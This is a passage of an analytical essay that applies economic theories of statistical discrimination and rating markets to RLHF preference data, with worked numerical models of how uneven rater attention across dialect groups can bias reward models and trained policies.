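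Raters must also pick a winner in each preference pair. If they treated answers in standard English as the employer treats Michael and answers in a dialect as the employer treats Wendy, they would choose the standard English answer in 74% of the pairs where the two were equally good. The Bradley–Terry formula would turn this into a reward gap of about 1.

### When unequal attention lasts

Echenique and Li prove that discrimination of this kind can last only when attention has an intermediate price. If information is nearly free, the employer compares the candidates closely and both work hard. If it is very expensive, the employer learns too little about either for hard work to pay. They also assume that candidates are likely to be productive and that hard work is cheap:

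$$h + l > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{C}{h-l} < \frac{h(1-h)}{h+l-2hl}$$

The first condition is necessary for the unequal outcome. If candidates were productive less often, the employer's way of comparing them could not make hard work worthwhile for Michael but not for Wendy. The second condition ensures that both candidates work hard when information is very easy to get. In the example, it requires $C$ to be below about 0.073. Because of this condition, the discrimination depends on how hard information is to get. It cannot come from self-confirming beliefs alone, as it does in Arrow's theory and in Coate and Loury's.

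With the numbers above, the employer would earn more if both candidates worked hard, but under further conditions the employer does best by discriminating. For example, let the chance of being productive be 65% with hard work and 60% without, and let hard work cost 0.024. The outcomes that can last are then:

| Price of attention ($\lambda$) | Who works hard | Most profitable for the employer |
|---|---|---|
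| Below 0.18 | Both | Both |
| 0.18 to 0.26 | Both, or only one | Both |
| 0.26 to 0.29 | Neither, or only one | Only one |
| Above 0.29 | Neither | Neither |

In the third row, if the employer treated the candidates alike, neither would work hard, and the employer would need more information to choose between two equally promising people. Favouring one of them gets some hard work and reduces the information the employer needs. The range is narrow, though, and depends on small differences. At a price of 0.27, Michael gains from working hard only if it costs him less than 0.0243, and Wendy only if it costs her less than 0.0230.

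Coate and Loury's employers would gain if the stereotype disappeared. An employer in the third row has no such incentive to fix the problem, because treating the candidates alike would make Wendy better off but Michael and the employer worse off.

Making attention easier can therefore either create or remove discrimination. When the model's attention-cost parameter falls from 0.32 to 0.27, the employer goes from not discriminating to finding discrimination the most profitable choice. The parameter must fall below 0.18 to rule discrimination out. Echenique and Li suggest that this may be why training programmes that tell supervisors to slow down and think have had mixed results. Similarly, giving raters slightly more time per pair may not reduce bias caused by inattention.

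In the model, discrimination is the employer's best choice only because the candidates compete for one promotion. If the employer dealt with each candidate separately, there would generally be one best way to treat a candidate, and it would be the same for identical people. The two answers in a preference pair also compete, but many pairs contain two answers in the same dialect, which limits how far the model applies to ratings.

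The other feature is that, in the model, getting information takes less effort when the employer is already fairly sure of the answer. Echenique and Li find that this assumption is critical, and that without it discrimination is harder to sustain as the most profitable outcome. A rater who has to read two long answers spends about the same time on them whatever the rater expects to find, so the model probably overstates how much effort raters would save by favouring one group.

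### Quotas when the employer can read more

In the patronizing equilibrium of Coate and Loury's model, a quota discourages the workers it is meant to help. Fosgerau, Sethi and Weibull (2023), in *Equilibrium Screening and Categorical Inequality*, find that a quota can instead encourage them when the employer chooses how closely to examine each candidate. Candidates in their model also choose how much effort to put into acquiring skills. There are typically several equilibria, so identical people from different groups can be treated differently. A quota for the disadvantaged group can destabilize the equilibrium with the least screening and effort, and so increase both. An earlier version of the paper, *Costly Screening and Categorical Inequality* (2021), defines the quota as a minimum number of acceptances from a group.

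The employer in the first example shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 minority applicants apply and 10 are suitable. Reading all the applications would cost 1,500, but hiring the 10 suitable applicants would earn the employer only 1,000. The employer therefore reads none and hires nobody, and nobody else in the group has a reason to become qualified.

Suppose that the employer must hire at least 10 of them. If it picks 10 without reading, it can expect one suitable applicant and nine unsuitable ones, a loss of 800. Reading all the applications and hiring the 10 suitable applicants loses only 500, so the employer reads. Qualifications now affect who is hired. Suppose this leads 10 more people in the group to acquire them. Reading still costs 1,500, but the employer now finds 20 suitable applicants and gains 2,000 from hiring them, so it would continue to read even if the quota ended.

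In Coate and Loury's model, the employer's test is free and fixed, so employers can meet a quota only by changing whom they accept. When employers choose how much to learn about applicants, a quota can instead lead them to read applications more closely, which makes qualifying more worthwhile. The models' results differ mainly because of this assumption about information.

An employer might also fill the quota without reading the applications. If reading an application cost 20 instead of 15, the employer would lose 1,000 by reading them all and would do better to pick 10 people at random. The quota would then give nobody a reason to become qualified.

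A payment for each minority applicant hired can work similarly. Bartoš and colleagues argued in 2013 that such payments bring a stereotyped group closer to the threshold for acceptance, which makes its applications more worth reading. In the example, a payment of 60 per hire raises the value of reading a minority application from 10 to 16, just above the cost of reading it. Coate and Loury's warning that a subsidy to employers can backfire assumes a fixed test, as does their result on quotas.

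Echenique and Li also find that a quota removes discrimination without creating a patronizing equilibrium. Their quota requires the employer to promote Michael and Wendy equally often. If Michael worked hard and Wendy did not, the employer could meet the quota only by favouring her when the two were equally productive. Michael is usually productive, so hard work would mainly help Wendy match him, which under the quota would usually win her the promotion. Hard work would therefore benefit her more than him, so an outcome in which only he worked hard could not last.

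The quota does not guarantee that both groups will work hard, because it does not change the outcomes without discrimination. When the price of attention in the table above is between 0.26 and 0.29, the only outcome left under a quota is the one in which neither group works hard.

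## A rating market in which the less-sampled group stays less trusted

In the models of Coate and Loury and of Echenique and Li, unequal treatment lasts because it discourages one group from making an effort. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (Che, Kim and Zhong, 2020) describes a market where it can last even though nobody's effort changes. Buyers rely on ratings from earlier buyers, as on a freelancing or ride-sharing site. If they choose one group less often, that group's good ratings become less reliable, which gives buyers a reason to keep choosing it less often.

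### How a good rating goes out of date

In the November 2024 version of the model, each seller belongs to one of two equally large groups and is, at any moment, either high-quality or low-quality. Quality does not depend on the group. It changes by chance, in both directions at the same rate $\delta$, so half of each group is always high-quality. Each seller also has a rating, good or bad. If the rating is wrong when the seller makes a sale, the buyer's experience corrects it with probability $\alpha$. Sales never make a correct rating wrong, but a change in the seller's quality does. (The symbols are again the paper's own, so several have new meanings.)

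Buyers see a seller's group and current rating. They do not see the seller's quality, past ratings or number of sales, so they judge how far to trust a good rating by how often well-rated sellers in that group trade. Let $\psi$ be the rate at which these sellers make sales, and let $H$ and $L$ be the numbers of high-quality and low-quality sellers among them. High-quality sellers turn into low-quality ones at rate $\delta$ and keep their good rating for the time being. The low-quality sellers leave this state either by improving again, at rate $\delta$, or by losing the rating after a sale, at rate $\psi\alpha$. When the two flows balance,

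$$\delta H = (\delta + \psi\alpha) L$$

and the share of high-quality sellers among the well rated is

$$\mu_G = \frac{H}{H+L} = 1 - \frac{\delta}{2\delta + \psi\alpha}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.2 a month, so a seller's quality changes every five months on average. If well-rated sellers make one sale a month, 78% of them are high-quality, and if they make three, 89% are. If they hardly ever sold anything, the share would be close to half, and a good rating would give buyers almost no information. The same rating rule applies to both groups, but good ratings are more reliable in the group that trades more because buyers catch more of the sellers who have got worse.

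Trade has the opposite effect on the reputation of badly rated sellers, because more sales let more of the good ones escape their bad rating. The share of high-quality sellers among badly rated sellers is $\delta/(2\delta + \psi\alpha)$, which falls from 22% with one sale a month to 11% with three.

### Why buyers follow other buyers

Buyers decide which group and which rating to search. If there are $\lambda$ buyers for each seller of that kind, each seller trades at rate $\lambda^k$ and each buyer at rate $\lambda^{k-1}$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1. Extra buyers therefore bring sellers more trade but slow each other down. A purchase costs $p$ and is worth $u_H$ to the buyer if the seller is high-quality and $u_L$ if not. Searching among well-rated sellers earns a buyer

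$$\lambda^{k-1}\,[\mu_G u_H + (1-\mu_G)u_L - p]$$

per month on average. More buyers reduce the first factor, which Che and colleagues call the congestion effect. They also raise $\mu_G$, because more frequent sales make good ratings more reliable. When this informational effect is the stronger of the two, a group's well-rated sellers become more attractive as more buyers seek them out.

If buyers shift towards one group's badly rated sellers, both effects lead them to move back. Buyers face more competition for those sellers, and the sellers who still have a bad rating are worse on average. In equilibrium, buyers therefore treat the two groups' badly rated sellers alike. Che and colleagues compare the result to a glass ceiling, since discrimination affects only sellers with good ratings.

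Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, describes a similar contrast in a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici. In that model, early discrimination corrects itself when employers learn from workers' successes and gets worse when they learn from failures. In the rating market, a sale can only improve a bad rating and can only damage a good one.

Che, Kim and Zhong's 2019 draft of the paper includes an example with the values of $\delta$ and $\alpha$ above, $u_H = 3$, $u_L = 1$, $p = 1.5$ and $k = 0.82$. With about 10 buyers for every 100 sellers, these values allow the following discriminatory equilibrium:

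| | Well rated, group 1 | Well rated, group 2 | Badly rated, either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales per seller each month | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Share who are high-quality | 89% | 55% | 48% |
| Buyer's average gain per purchase | 1.29 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Purchases per buyer each month | 0.79 | 1.67 | 2.18 |
| Buyer's average gain each month | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Buyers who search in group 2 get worse sellers but find them sooner, so all buyers do equally well and none has a reason to search elsewhere. Across both ratings, sellers in group 1 make more than three times as many sales as sellers in group 2, although the groups are equally good. Buyers are right about both groups' ratings.

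### When discrimination can last

The example works because $k$ is high, which means that extra buyers lead to almost proportionally more trade and hardly get in each other's way. Che and colleagues prove that a discriminatory equilibrium requires $k$ to be above

$$\underline{k} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{1 - \frac{u_H - u_L}{2(u_H - p)}}\right)$$

which is 0.79 here. (They assume that an average seller is worth the price, since otherwise nobody would trade.) The introduction to the 2024 version describes the necessary matching friction as intermediate, but the theorem sets only this lower limit on $k$. The 2019 draft's description, that matching friction must be small, fits the theorem better.

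The number of buyers must also be intermediate, between about 3 and 13 per 100 sellers in the example. Ratings are uninformative in both groups when there are very few buyers and almost perfect in both when there are very many, so in either case knowing a seller's group adds little to knowing the rating.

Equal treatment is always an equilibrium too, but it can be unstable. In the example, it is unstable when there are between about 3 and 7 buyers per 100 sellers. If a few buyers then drift towards group 1's well-rated sellers, those sellers' ratings improve enough to attract more buyers, and the market moves away from equal treatment. With 10 buyers per 100 sellers, equal treatment and the pattern in the table are both stable, so the outcome depends on where the market starts. If there is only one equilibrium with equal treatment, then whenever discriminatory equilibria exist, at least one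 of them is stable.

Che and colleagues therefore regard discrimination as a more robust prediction in their model than in Coate and Loury's, where groups are treated differently only if a single group could settle at more than one level of investment. Each group's outcomes also depend on the other's, unlike in Coate and Loury's model. Under equal treatment, sellers in group 1 would make about a third fewer sales than in the table, and sellers in group 2 would make more than twice as many.

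Better ratings do not necessarily reduce discrimination. Raising $\alpha$ or lowering $\delta$ has the same effect on the market as adding buyers, so an improvement can move a market from the range where ratings are too weak to support discrimination into the range where they support it. Only a further improvement then removes it. Unequal group sizes widen the range of buyer numbers at which discrimination can occur. Discrimination against the smaller group is possible with more buyers, and against the larger group with fewer.

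### Reviews on a ride-sharing site

Evidence from a real rating market is more encouraging. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (Lambin and Palikot, 2026) uses data from BlaBlaCar, a French site where drivers sell seats on long trips. New drivers from ethnic minorities earned 11.6% less than otherwise similar drivers, mainly because they sold fewer seats. The difference shrank as drivers collected reviews and was no longer statistically significant after about twenty reviews. Demand for rides jumped during a railway strike in 2018, so drivers who were on the road then collected reviews faster. They earned more afterwards, and the effect was 61% larger for minority drivers.

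Undersampling seems to have been part of these drivers' problem, but they could overcome it, perhaps partly because BlaBlaCar passengers see a driver's full review history and don't have to guess from the driver's group how well other passengers have tested a rating. Drivers can also cut their prices to attract early passengers, whereas the price in Che and colleagues' model is fixed. Lambin and Palikot estimate that new minority drivers charged 7.2% less than the price that would have earned them the most in the short run, compared with 4.7% less for other new drivers.

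Passengers' beliefs were also wrong initially. According to Lambin and Palikot's statistical model, passengers expected a new minority driver to deliver a ride worth 3.06 out of 5, but they gave these drivers 4.92 on average after the trip. Reviews can correct such a mistake. In the discriminatory equilibrium above, buyers' beliefs about the group are already correct, so another accurate review of one seller doesn't change how they treat the group. Lambin and Palikot also simulated more informative ratings, which narrowed the gap in expected profits by a fifth, and less informative ones, which widened it. These simulations show no sign that a moderate improvement in ratings worsens discrimination, though they covered only one system of each kind.

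### How far the market resembles preference data

To apply the model to preference data, let the two groups be text groups, for example prompts in standard English and prompts in African American English. The closest counterparts are then:

| Rating market | Preference data |
|---|---|
| Seller | A type of answer that the policy gives to one group's prompts |
| Rating | The reward model's score for such answers |
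| Sale | A comparison that includes such an answer |
| Chance that a sale corrects a wrong rating | Chance that the rater reads carefully and the label changes the score |
| Change in a seller's quality | Change in the policy's answers as training goes on |
| Buyer's choice of where to search | Developer's choice of what to show raters |
| Competition between buyers | None |
| Price | None |

The match is closest for ratings that go out of date. Developers often collect preferences in rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe how each round samples new answers from the current policy, because training has moved the policy away from the answers the old reward model was trained on. Any new answers that score well without being good resemble the well-rated sellers whose quality has dropped. The reward model learns about these answers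 only if raters compare them, so if one group's prompts get fewer comparisons, high scores on those prompts will be less trustworthy.

If raters carefully read only a third as many of one group's comparisons, the effect is the same as collecting a third as many, because sales and the chance of a correction appear in the formula for $\mu_G$ only as the product $\psi\alpha$. In the numerical example, the share of high scores that are deserved would fall from 89% to 78%. This probably understates the damage from inattention, because a sale that fails to correct a rating leaves it unchanged, whereas a rater who skims still produces a label, which may be wrong.

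A seller's old rating can become false, but an old preference label remains true of the two answers the rater compared, even if the policy no longer writes such answers. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training, using a large reward model in place of human raters, and found that combining the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones.

Ratings influence later sampling much less in preference data than in a market where buyers use them to find good sellers. Raters normally don't see the reward model's scores, and developers choose which answers they compare. *PILAF* (2025), a paper on sampling answers for comparison, recounts that Anthropic drew answers for Claude's preference data from models at different stages of training, and that Meta varied the randomness of Llama 2's answers. Neither practice directs raters towards the group whose scores are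 already more reliable.

A buyer wants a good seller now, while a developer wants labels that improve the reward model, and these are often most useful where earlier labels are scarce. A developer who knows that one group's prompts have received little careful reading therefore has a reason to collect more comparisons on those prompts.

On public comparison sites, the raters are also users who want good answers, so the operator's interest is closer to a buyer's. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare answers from two unnamed models, and the site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for the smaller company Reka was 3.3%. LMArena explained in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it showed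 the best models more often "to improve the user experience". Singh and colleagues recommended giving priority to pairs with few or inconsistent results instead. By April 2026, Arena's policy was typically to give public models equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments (Arena, 2026). This unequal sampling was between models, not demographic groups, but it shows that good scores can lead to more sampling when an operator wants to please its raters.

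Competition limits discrimination in the market, because some buyers settle for group 2 when too many others are searching in group 1. Raters don't compete in this way, since any number of them can read answers to the same group's prompts. If a developer sent comparisons wherever scores were already most reliable, nothing would push attention back towards the neglected group. But a developer can change the allocation on its own.

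*Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings* (Smit and Santos, 2026) simulates a platform with this kind of control, where users sometimes wrongly give bad ratings to providers from a marginalised group. Promoting highly rated providers helped users but reduced demand for that group. Reserving places in the search results for well-rated members of the group made outcomes much fairer and left users only slightly worse off. Reserving a share of comparisons for one group's prompts would similarly keep that group's scores up to date, provided that raters read those comparisons. Unequal attention could still sustain itself through the quality of the policy's answers, because that effect does not depend on how many comparisons each group gets.

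## A worked model of inattentive raters and the reward they produce

How unequal attention affects the finished policy depends on what raters do when they skim and on how the developer uses the reward. We can calculate both effects with a small model. Its numbers are invented for illustration, but researchers have published most of its parts separately.

### Labels from raters who sometimes skim

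Take a preference pair in which one answer is better, and let $\Delta$ be the reward gap that would explain the choices of fully attentive raters. With probability $a$, the attention, a rater reads both answers and chooses the better one with the Bradley–Terry probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Otherwise the rater skims and picks the better answer with probability $q$. The share of raters who choose the better answer is then

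$$p = a\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-a)\,q$$

and the developer, who sees only the labels, fits a reward gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If raters skim at random, $q$ is 0.5. If they go by a surface cue, $q$ is higher when the cue tends to point to the better answer and lower when it tends to point to the worse one.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used an early version of this formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's comparisons of short video clips. When fitting the reward, they assumed that raters responded at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however large the difference between clips is. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) estimated the rate from the data instead. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to ratings of language models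 in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assuming that careless raters choose between answers with equal probability.

In these versions, attention doesn't depend on what the rater is reading. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey, describes a model that allows this dependence by giving each worker separate error rates for items from different groups.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analyses the closest published model. In it, the log-odds of a rater's choice equal a default tendency plus the product of the true quality gap and an attention multiplier, which can differ from pair to pair. Xing's model and the one used here nearly agree when the answers are close in quality, because random skimming shrinks a small gap roughly in proportion to attention. They differ when one answer is much worse. For example, attention of 0.5 reduces a gap of 4 to 2 in Xing's model,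 but to only 1.05 in the model used here.

### Attention that differs by text group

Suppose that raters read carefully 90% of the time when the prompt is in standard English and 50% of the time when it is in African American English, and that the true gap is 2 for both. If raters choose at random when they skim, the fitted gap is 1.68 for standard English and 0.80 for African American English. The table also shows the fitted gap when one answer is much worse, and when skimming raters follow a misleading cue that picks the better answer only 20% of the time.

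| Attention | True gap 2, random skimming | True gap 4, random skimming | True gap 2, misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.68 | 2.65 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.60 | −0.39 |

Random skimming shrinks the reward gap between two answers but doesn't change which one gets the higher reward. That does no harm under best-of-N, which keeps the highest-reward answer out of several. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that the outcome of best-of-N depends only on how the reward ranks the answers.

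A policy trained under a penalty also depends on the size of the gap. If $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model gives each of two answers half the time, the trained policy gives the better one exactly as often as raters chose it. That is 84% of the time for prompts in standard English and 69% for prompts in African American English, compared with 88% if raters always read carefully.

The difference matters more when the worse answer is very bad, such as when it contains dangerous advice. With a true gap of 4, the policy gives the bad answer 2% of the time if raters always read, 7% if their attention is 0.9 and 26% if it is 0.5. At an attention of 0.5, half of all choices are coin flips, so the better answer can win at most 75% of the time and the fitted gap can't exceed 1.10, however dangerous the other answer is.

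Equal inattention would be easier to correct. If raters skimmed half of all pairs, the developer could largely make up for it by lowering $\beta$, which lets the policy move further for the same reward. When attention is unequal, no single value of $\beta$ suits both groups. Lowering it to 0.48 would raise the share of better answers from 69% to 84% for prompts in African American English, but also from 84% to 97% for prompts in standard English.

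Inattention also makes labels less informative. Xing shows that when attention is low, the information in each label is proportional to the square of attention. Raters who read a third as often must therefore provide about nine times as many labels to establish which answer is better.

### When the order changes even though every majority is right

When a prompt has three or more answers, random skimming by raters can cause the fitted reward to rank them in the wrong order. Xing gives an example in which, in every pair, most raters choose the better answer, yet the fitted reward ranks the second-best answer first. This error occurs only if attention differs between pairs of answers to the same prompt, as it would if raters reacted to the dialect of the answers.

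Suppose that answer A is in a dialect and has a true reward of 4, while B and C are in standard English and have true rewards of 2 and 0. Raters always read carefully when they compare B with C. When A is in the pair, they read carefully only 20% of the time and otherwise choose at random. They then choose A over B 58% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. No three rewards fit all these figures, because raters favor A over B and strongly favor B over C, but favor A over C only slightly. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the closest fit gives rewards of 0.95 to A, 1.14 to B and 0 to C. Best-of-N would pick B, though no rater has marked A down for its dialect. With these true rewards, the fitted model ranks B above A whenever raters read the pairs with A carefully less than 31% of the time.

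Xing looked for inconsistencies of this kind in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena. The inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds between pairs of models, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average. The data combine votes from many prompts and voters, and combining votes this way can create the same pattern, so the result is consistent with uneven attention but does not establish it.

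### When a misleading cue reverses the sign

If raters skim by a cue that points the wrong way, even a single pair can end up with the wrong sign. This happens when fewer than half of the raters choose the better answer, that is, when attention falls below

$$a^* = \frac{0.5 - q}{\sigma(\Delta) - q}$$

With a true gap of 2 and $q = 0.2$, the limit is 0.44. It rises to 0.56 for a gap of 1 and 0.71 for a gap of 0.5, so inattention reverses small differences in quality first. Once the sign is wrong, best-of-N always chooses the worse answer, and more labels of the same kind only make the developer more confident in the wrong order.

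Length is a plausible cue for inattentive raters, and whether it misleads them depends on the material. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters compared legal work that was deliberately varied in quality, and about 66% of their advantage over chance was associated with length. Legal work may need length to cover details and exceptions, so the cue could help there. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the answers raters preferred for clinical questions tended to be longer but to score lower on safety. Neither result shows that raters were skimming, since careful readers may also prefer long answers.

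Rewards can also differ between groups that receive equal attention, because a cue can be reliable for one group's text and misleading for another's. Suppose attention is 0.5 and the true gap is 2 for both groups. If the cue points to the better answer 80% of the time in one group and 20% in the other, the fitted gaps are 1.66 and 0.16.

Some researchers describe unreliable raters with a multiplier alone, as in Xing's formula without the default. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives each rater a separate multiplier, while Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let it vary with each comparison. A rater with a multiplier of zero chooses by coin flip, so this kind of formula cannot describe raters who usually choose the worse answer. Horter and colleagues tested their method on simulated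 labels from such raters, with the biased answer beating the correct one three times out of four, and used low multipliers to reduce the influence of suspect labels.

The labels alone are not enough to identify which of these problems is present. If 69% of raters choose one answer, all of them may have read carefully and found a gap of 0.80, or half may have skimmed and chosen at random when the gap was 2. The answers may also be equally good, with half of the raters choosing by a cue that favours that answer 88% of the time. Xing proves that this ambiguity is general, and that neither more labels nor a larger reward model can resolve it without further assumptions or measurements.

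### From biased labels to a changed policy

Shapira and colleagues work out how biased labels change a policy, using the example of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They divide answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. A penalised policy gives more agreeing answers than the starting model if agreement is correlated with high reward among the starting model's answers. The size of the change also depends on how evenly the starting model's answers were split between agreeing and correcting.

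The same result applies to answers in a dialect. Suppose a dialect answer is truly better by 2, but raters read carefully only 30% of the time and otherwise use the misleading cue, so its fitted reward is lower by 0.39. With $\beta$ at 1, training reduces how often a model gives the dialect answer from 50% of the time to 40%, or from 10% to 7%.

To find out whether raters' choices produce such a tilt, Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds of those choices over every pair with one answer of each kind. If a single set of rewards can fit all the choices, the sign of this average determines which kind of answer gets the higher average reward, and therefore which kind becomes more common when training moves the policy only a little. The average can favor one kind even when raters choose the other more often, because a few very lopsided pairs can outweigh many close ones.

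Random skimming affects lopsided pairs most, so it can reverse the direction of training. Suppose careful raters would prefer a confident answer to a cautious one 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the confident answer is badly wrong. The average log-odds of preferring the confident answer are −0.09, so a little training makes confident answers rarer. If half of the choices are coin flips, the percentages become 55% and 25.5%, and the average log-odds rise to +0.07. A little training now makes confident answers more common, even though most ratings in each pair still favor the answer that careful raters would prefer.

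Shapira and colleagues also measured the tilt in publicly available reward models. For each prompt that contained a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. Agreement got the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N produced more agreement as the number of candidate answers grew, while on the others it produced less. These results support the step from reward to behaviour, but the researchers did not examine the raters behind the reward models, so the results cannot show whether inattention contributed to the tilt.

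### Rater groups with opposite tastes

When raters disagree, the developer fits the reward to the average of their choice probabilities, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out. If raters skim at random, the share who choose answer A is

$$p_A = 0.5 + \sum_g s_g\, a_g\,\bigl(\sigma(\Delta_g) - 0.5\bigr)$$

where $s_g$ is a group's share of the labels, $a_g$ is its attention, and $\Delta_g$ is its own reward gap in favour of A. A group's influence is therefore proportional to its share times its attention.

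Suppose 60% of raters are younger users who prefer a detailed answer by a gap of 2, and 40% are older users who prefer a short answer by the same gap. If the younger users' attention is 0.5 and the older users' is 0.9, the weights are 0.30 and 0.36. The short answer wins 52% of the comparisons, so it gets the higher reward. If attention were 0.9 in both groups, the detailed answer would win 57% of them.

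Best-of-N would now give everyone the short answer, even though the fitted gap is only 0.09. A penalised policy with $\beta$ at 1 would give it 52% of the time, so the smaller group's advantage would have little effect. Penalised training therefore limits the damage in this case, but when random skimming shrinks the gaps on one group's prompts, it does worse than best-of-N.

If raters who skim relied on a surface cue such as length, their choices would act like the votes of an additional group. In the example, 34% of all choices come from skimming. If more than 57% of those choices favor the longer answer, the detailed answer wins after all, and the younger users get what they want because of the skimmers' habit rather than their own preferences.

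### A trap for groups that start low

The model so far treats attention as fixed, but raters may read less when reading seems unlikely to change their decision, as people did in the résumé experiments.

Suppose that each answer to a group's prompts is good with probability $x$ and bad otherwise, independently of the other answer in the pair. Reading helps only if one answer is good and the other is bad, which happens in a share $2x(1-x)$ of pairs. A random guess would be right in half of those, so reading raises the chance of a correct label by $x(1-x)$. Let $b$ be the value of a correct label to the rater and $c$ the cost of reading. The rater reads if

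$$x(1-x)\,b > c$$

The left side is largest when half the answers are good and small when nearly all are good or nearly all are bad. A similar expression, which *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) calls learnability, appears in training on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that prompts a model always or never solves provide no training signal. A low success rate weakens the signal in that setting, but with human raters it can eliminate it while some answers are still good, because nobody thinks the pairs are worth reading.

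With $b$ at 1 and $c$ at 0.15, raters read only when $x$ is between 0.18 and 0.82. Suppose 30% of the answers to one group's prompts are good at first, compared with 15% for another group. Suppose also that each round of training on carefully read pairs doubles the odds of a good answer, while random labels change nothing. The first group's share rises from 30% to 46%, 63%, 77% and 87%, and then raters stop reading because almost any answer they choose will be good. The second group's share stays at 15% because the gain from reading is 0.13, just below $c$.

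In this loop, the policy takes the place of the workers in Arrow's theory. Unlike the groups in his theory and in Coate and Loury's model, the two groups here started at different levels, perhaps because the starting model was trained on less text in one dialect.

Wrong beliefs can lead raters to treat identical groups differently, at least for a time. Suppose that 30% of each group's answers are good, but raters think the figure for one group is 15%. They don't read that group's pairs, so they never discover their mistake, and the belief lasts even though it remains false. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) calls a similar pattern in hiring "perpetual underestimation", in which employers who underestimate a group hire few of its members and so learn little about it. *The road not taken* describes the same problem in social life, where people who avoid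 someone never test their negative assumptions.

A misleading cue can make the raters' mistaken belief true. If raters who expect 15% of answers to be good choose by a cue that picks the better answer only 20% of the time, training on their labels makes the answers worse. Careful labels with a true gap of 2 double the odds of a good answer, while on the same scale the cue-based labels multiply the odds by 0.62. The share of good answers falls from 30% to 21% after one round and to 14% after two. By then, even a rater who knew the true share would decide not to read the answers. The belief has confirmed itself, although the two groups began identical. This result requires both a mistaken belief and a cue that leads raters to reward bad answers, so it needs more assumptions than an explanation based on inattention alone.

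### Ways out of the trap

The calculation treats each group's prompts as separate, but a reward model applies what it learns from one kind of text to similar texts. Suppose a third of each improvement for the first group, measured in log-odds, carries over to the second. The second group's share of good answers then rises from 15% to 18% after one round and to 22% after two, at which point raters start to read its pairs. In this example, a carryover of about 9% is enough, because the second group only has to get from 15% to just over 18%. A group that starts much lower, or whose prompts call for different knowledge, would need a larger carryover.

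The incentive to read also depends on what raters gain from a correct label. A user who will use the chosen answer benefits from choosing well. A paid rater who earns the same for any label has no financial reason to read either group's pairs, which makes $b$ zero. Attention is then equally poor for both groups, so the trap no longer creates a gap between them, but neither group's answers improve. If such a rater reads out of conscientiousness, or because a supervisor requires it, attention need not depend on $x$ either.

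Paying raters for accuracy restores their incentive to read, but the payment needed depends on $x$. Raising $b$ from 1 to 1.18 would get raters to read the pairs from the group with 15% good answers. If only 5% of a group's answers were good, $b$ would have to be almost 3.2.

Test questions could avoid this problem. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a bonus that depends on a rater's performance on "golden questions", which are pairs with a clear right answer and the same format as ordinary ones. If raters can't recognise them, they have a reason to read any pair because it might be a test, regardless of how good the group's answers usually are. Suppose that 5% of every group's pairs are tests and that reading raises the chance of passing one from 50% to 100%. A bonus of more than 6 per test then makes every pair worth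 reading. The developer would have to spread the tests evenly across groups, because raters who noticed that tests were always in standard English would keep skimming the other pairs.

### Picking the best answer and flagging a bad one

In pairwise comparison, the neglected group is the one whose share of good answers is further from one half. If a policy gives good answers to 90% of one group's prompts and 75% of another's, the gains from reading are 0.09 and 0.19. With $c$ at 0.15, raters read only the second group's pairs, and one more round of training raises its share of good answers to 86%. Here, unequal attention would narrow the gap between the groups. This may be the more realistic case for a capable model on ordinary requests. The trap is more likely where good answers are rare, as they may be for difficult questions or in languages the model handles badly.

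Other rating tasks create the incentives that the employers and landlords faced. A rater who searches a long list of answers from both groups for an excellent one would read fewer answers from a group they expect little of. A rater who flags harmful answers would read more answers from that group.

The prediction for picking the best answer holds only if the rater chooses from one list containing answers from both groups. A rater may instead have to choose one of eight answers to the same dialect prompt, all from one group. If each answer has a 15% chance of being good, reading all eight raises the chance of choosing a good one from 15% to 73%. If each has an 80% chance, reading them all raises it from 80% to almost 100%. The rater then gains more from reading the weaker group's answers, even though the task is still to pick the best one. To test whether raters behave this way, a study would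 have to record what they read in both kinds of task and how good they expected each group's answers to be.

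## What recordings of raters show about their attention

The worked model relied on assumptions about how carefully raters read. Since 2025, researchers have recorded what people read before they choose between two answers. Raters often skip text, especially towards the end of an answer, and some barely read at all. But none of these studies compares attention between rater groups or text groups, and no other study of preference ratings that does so has been found. The central premise, that attention differs by group, is therefore still untested.

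### Mouse tracking

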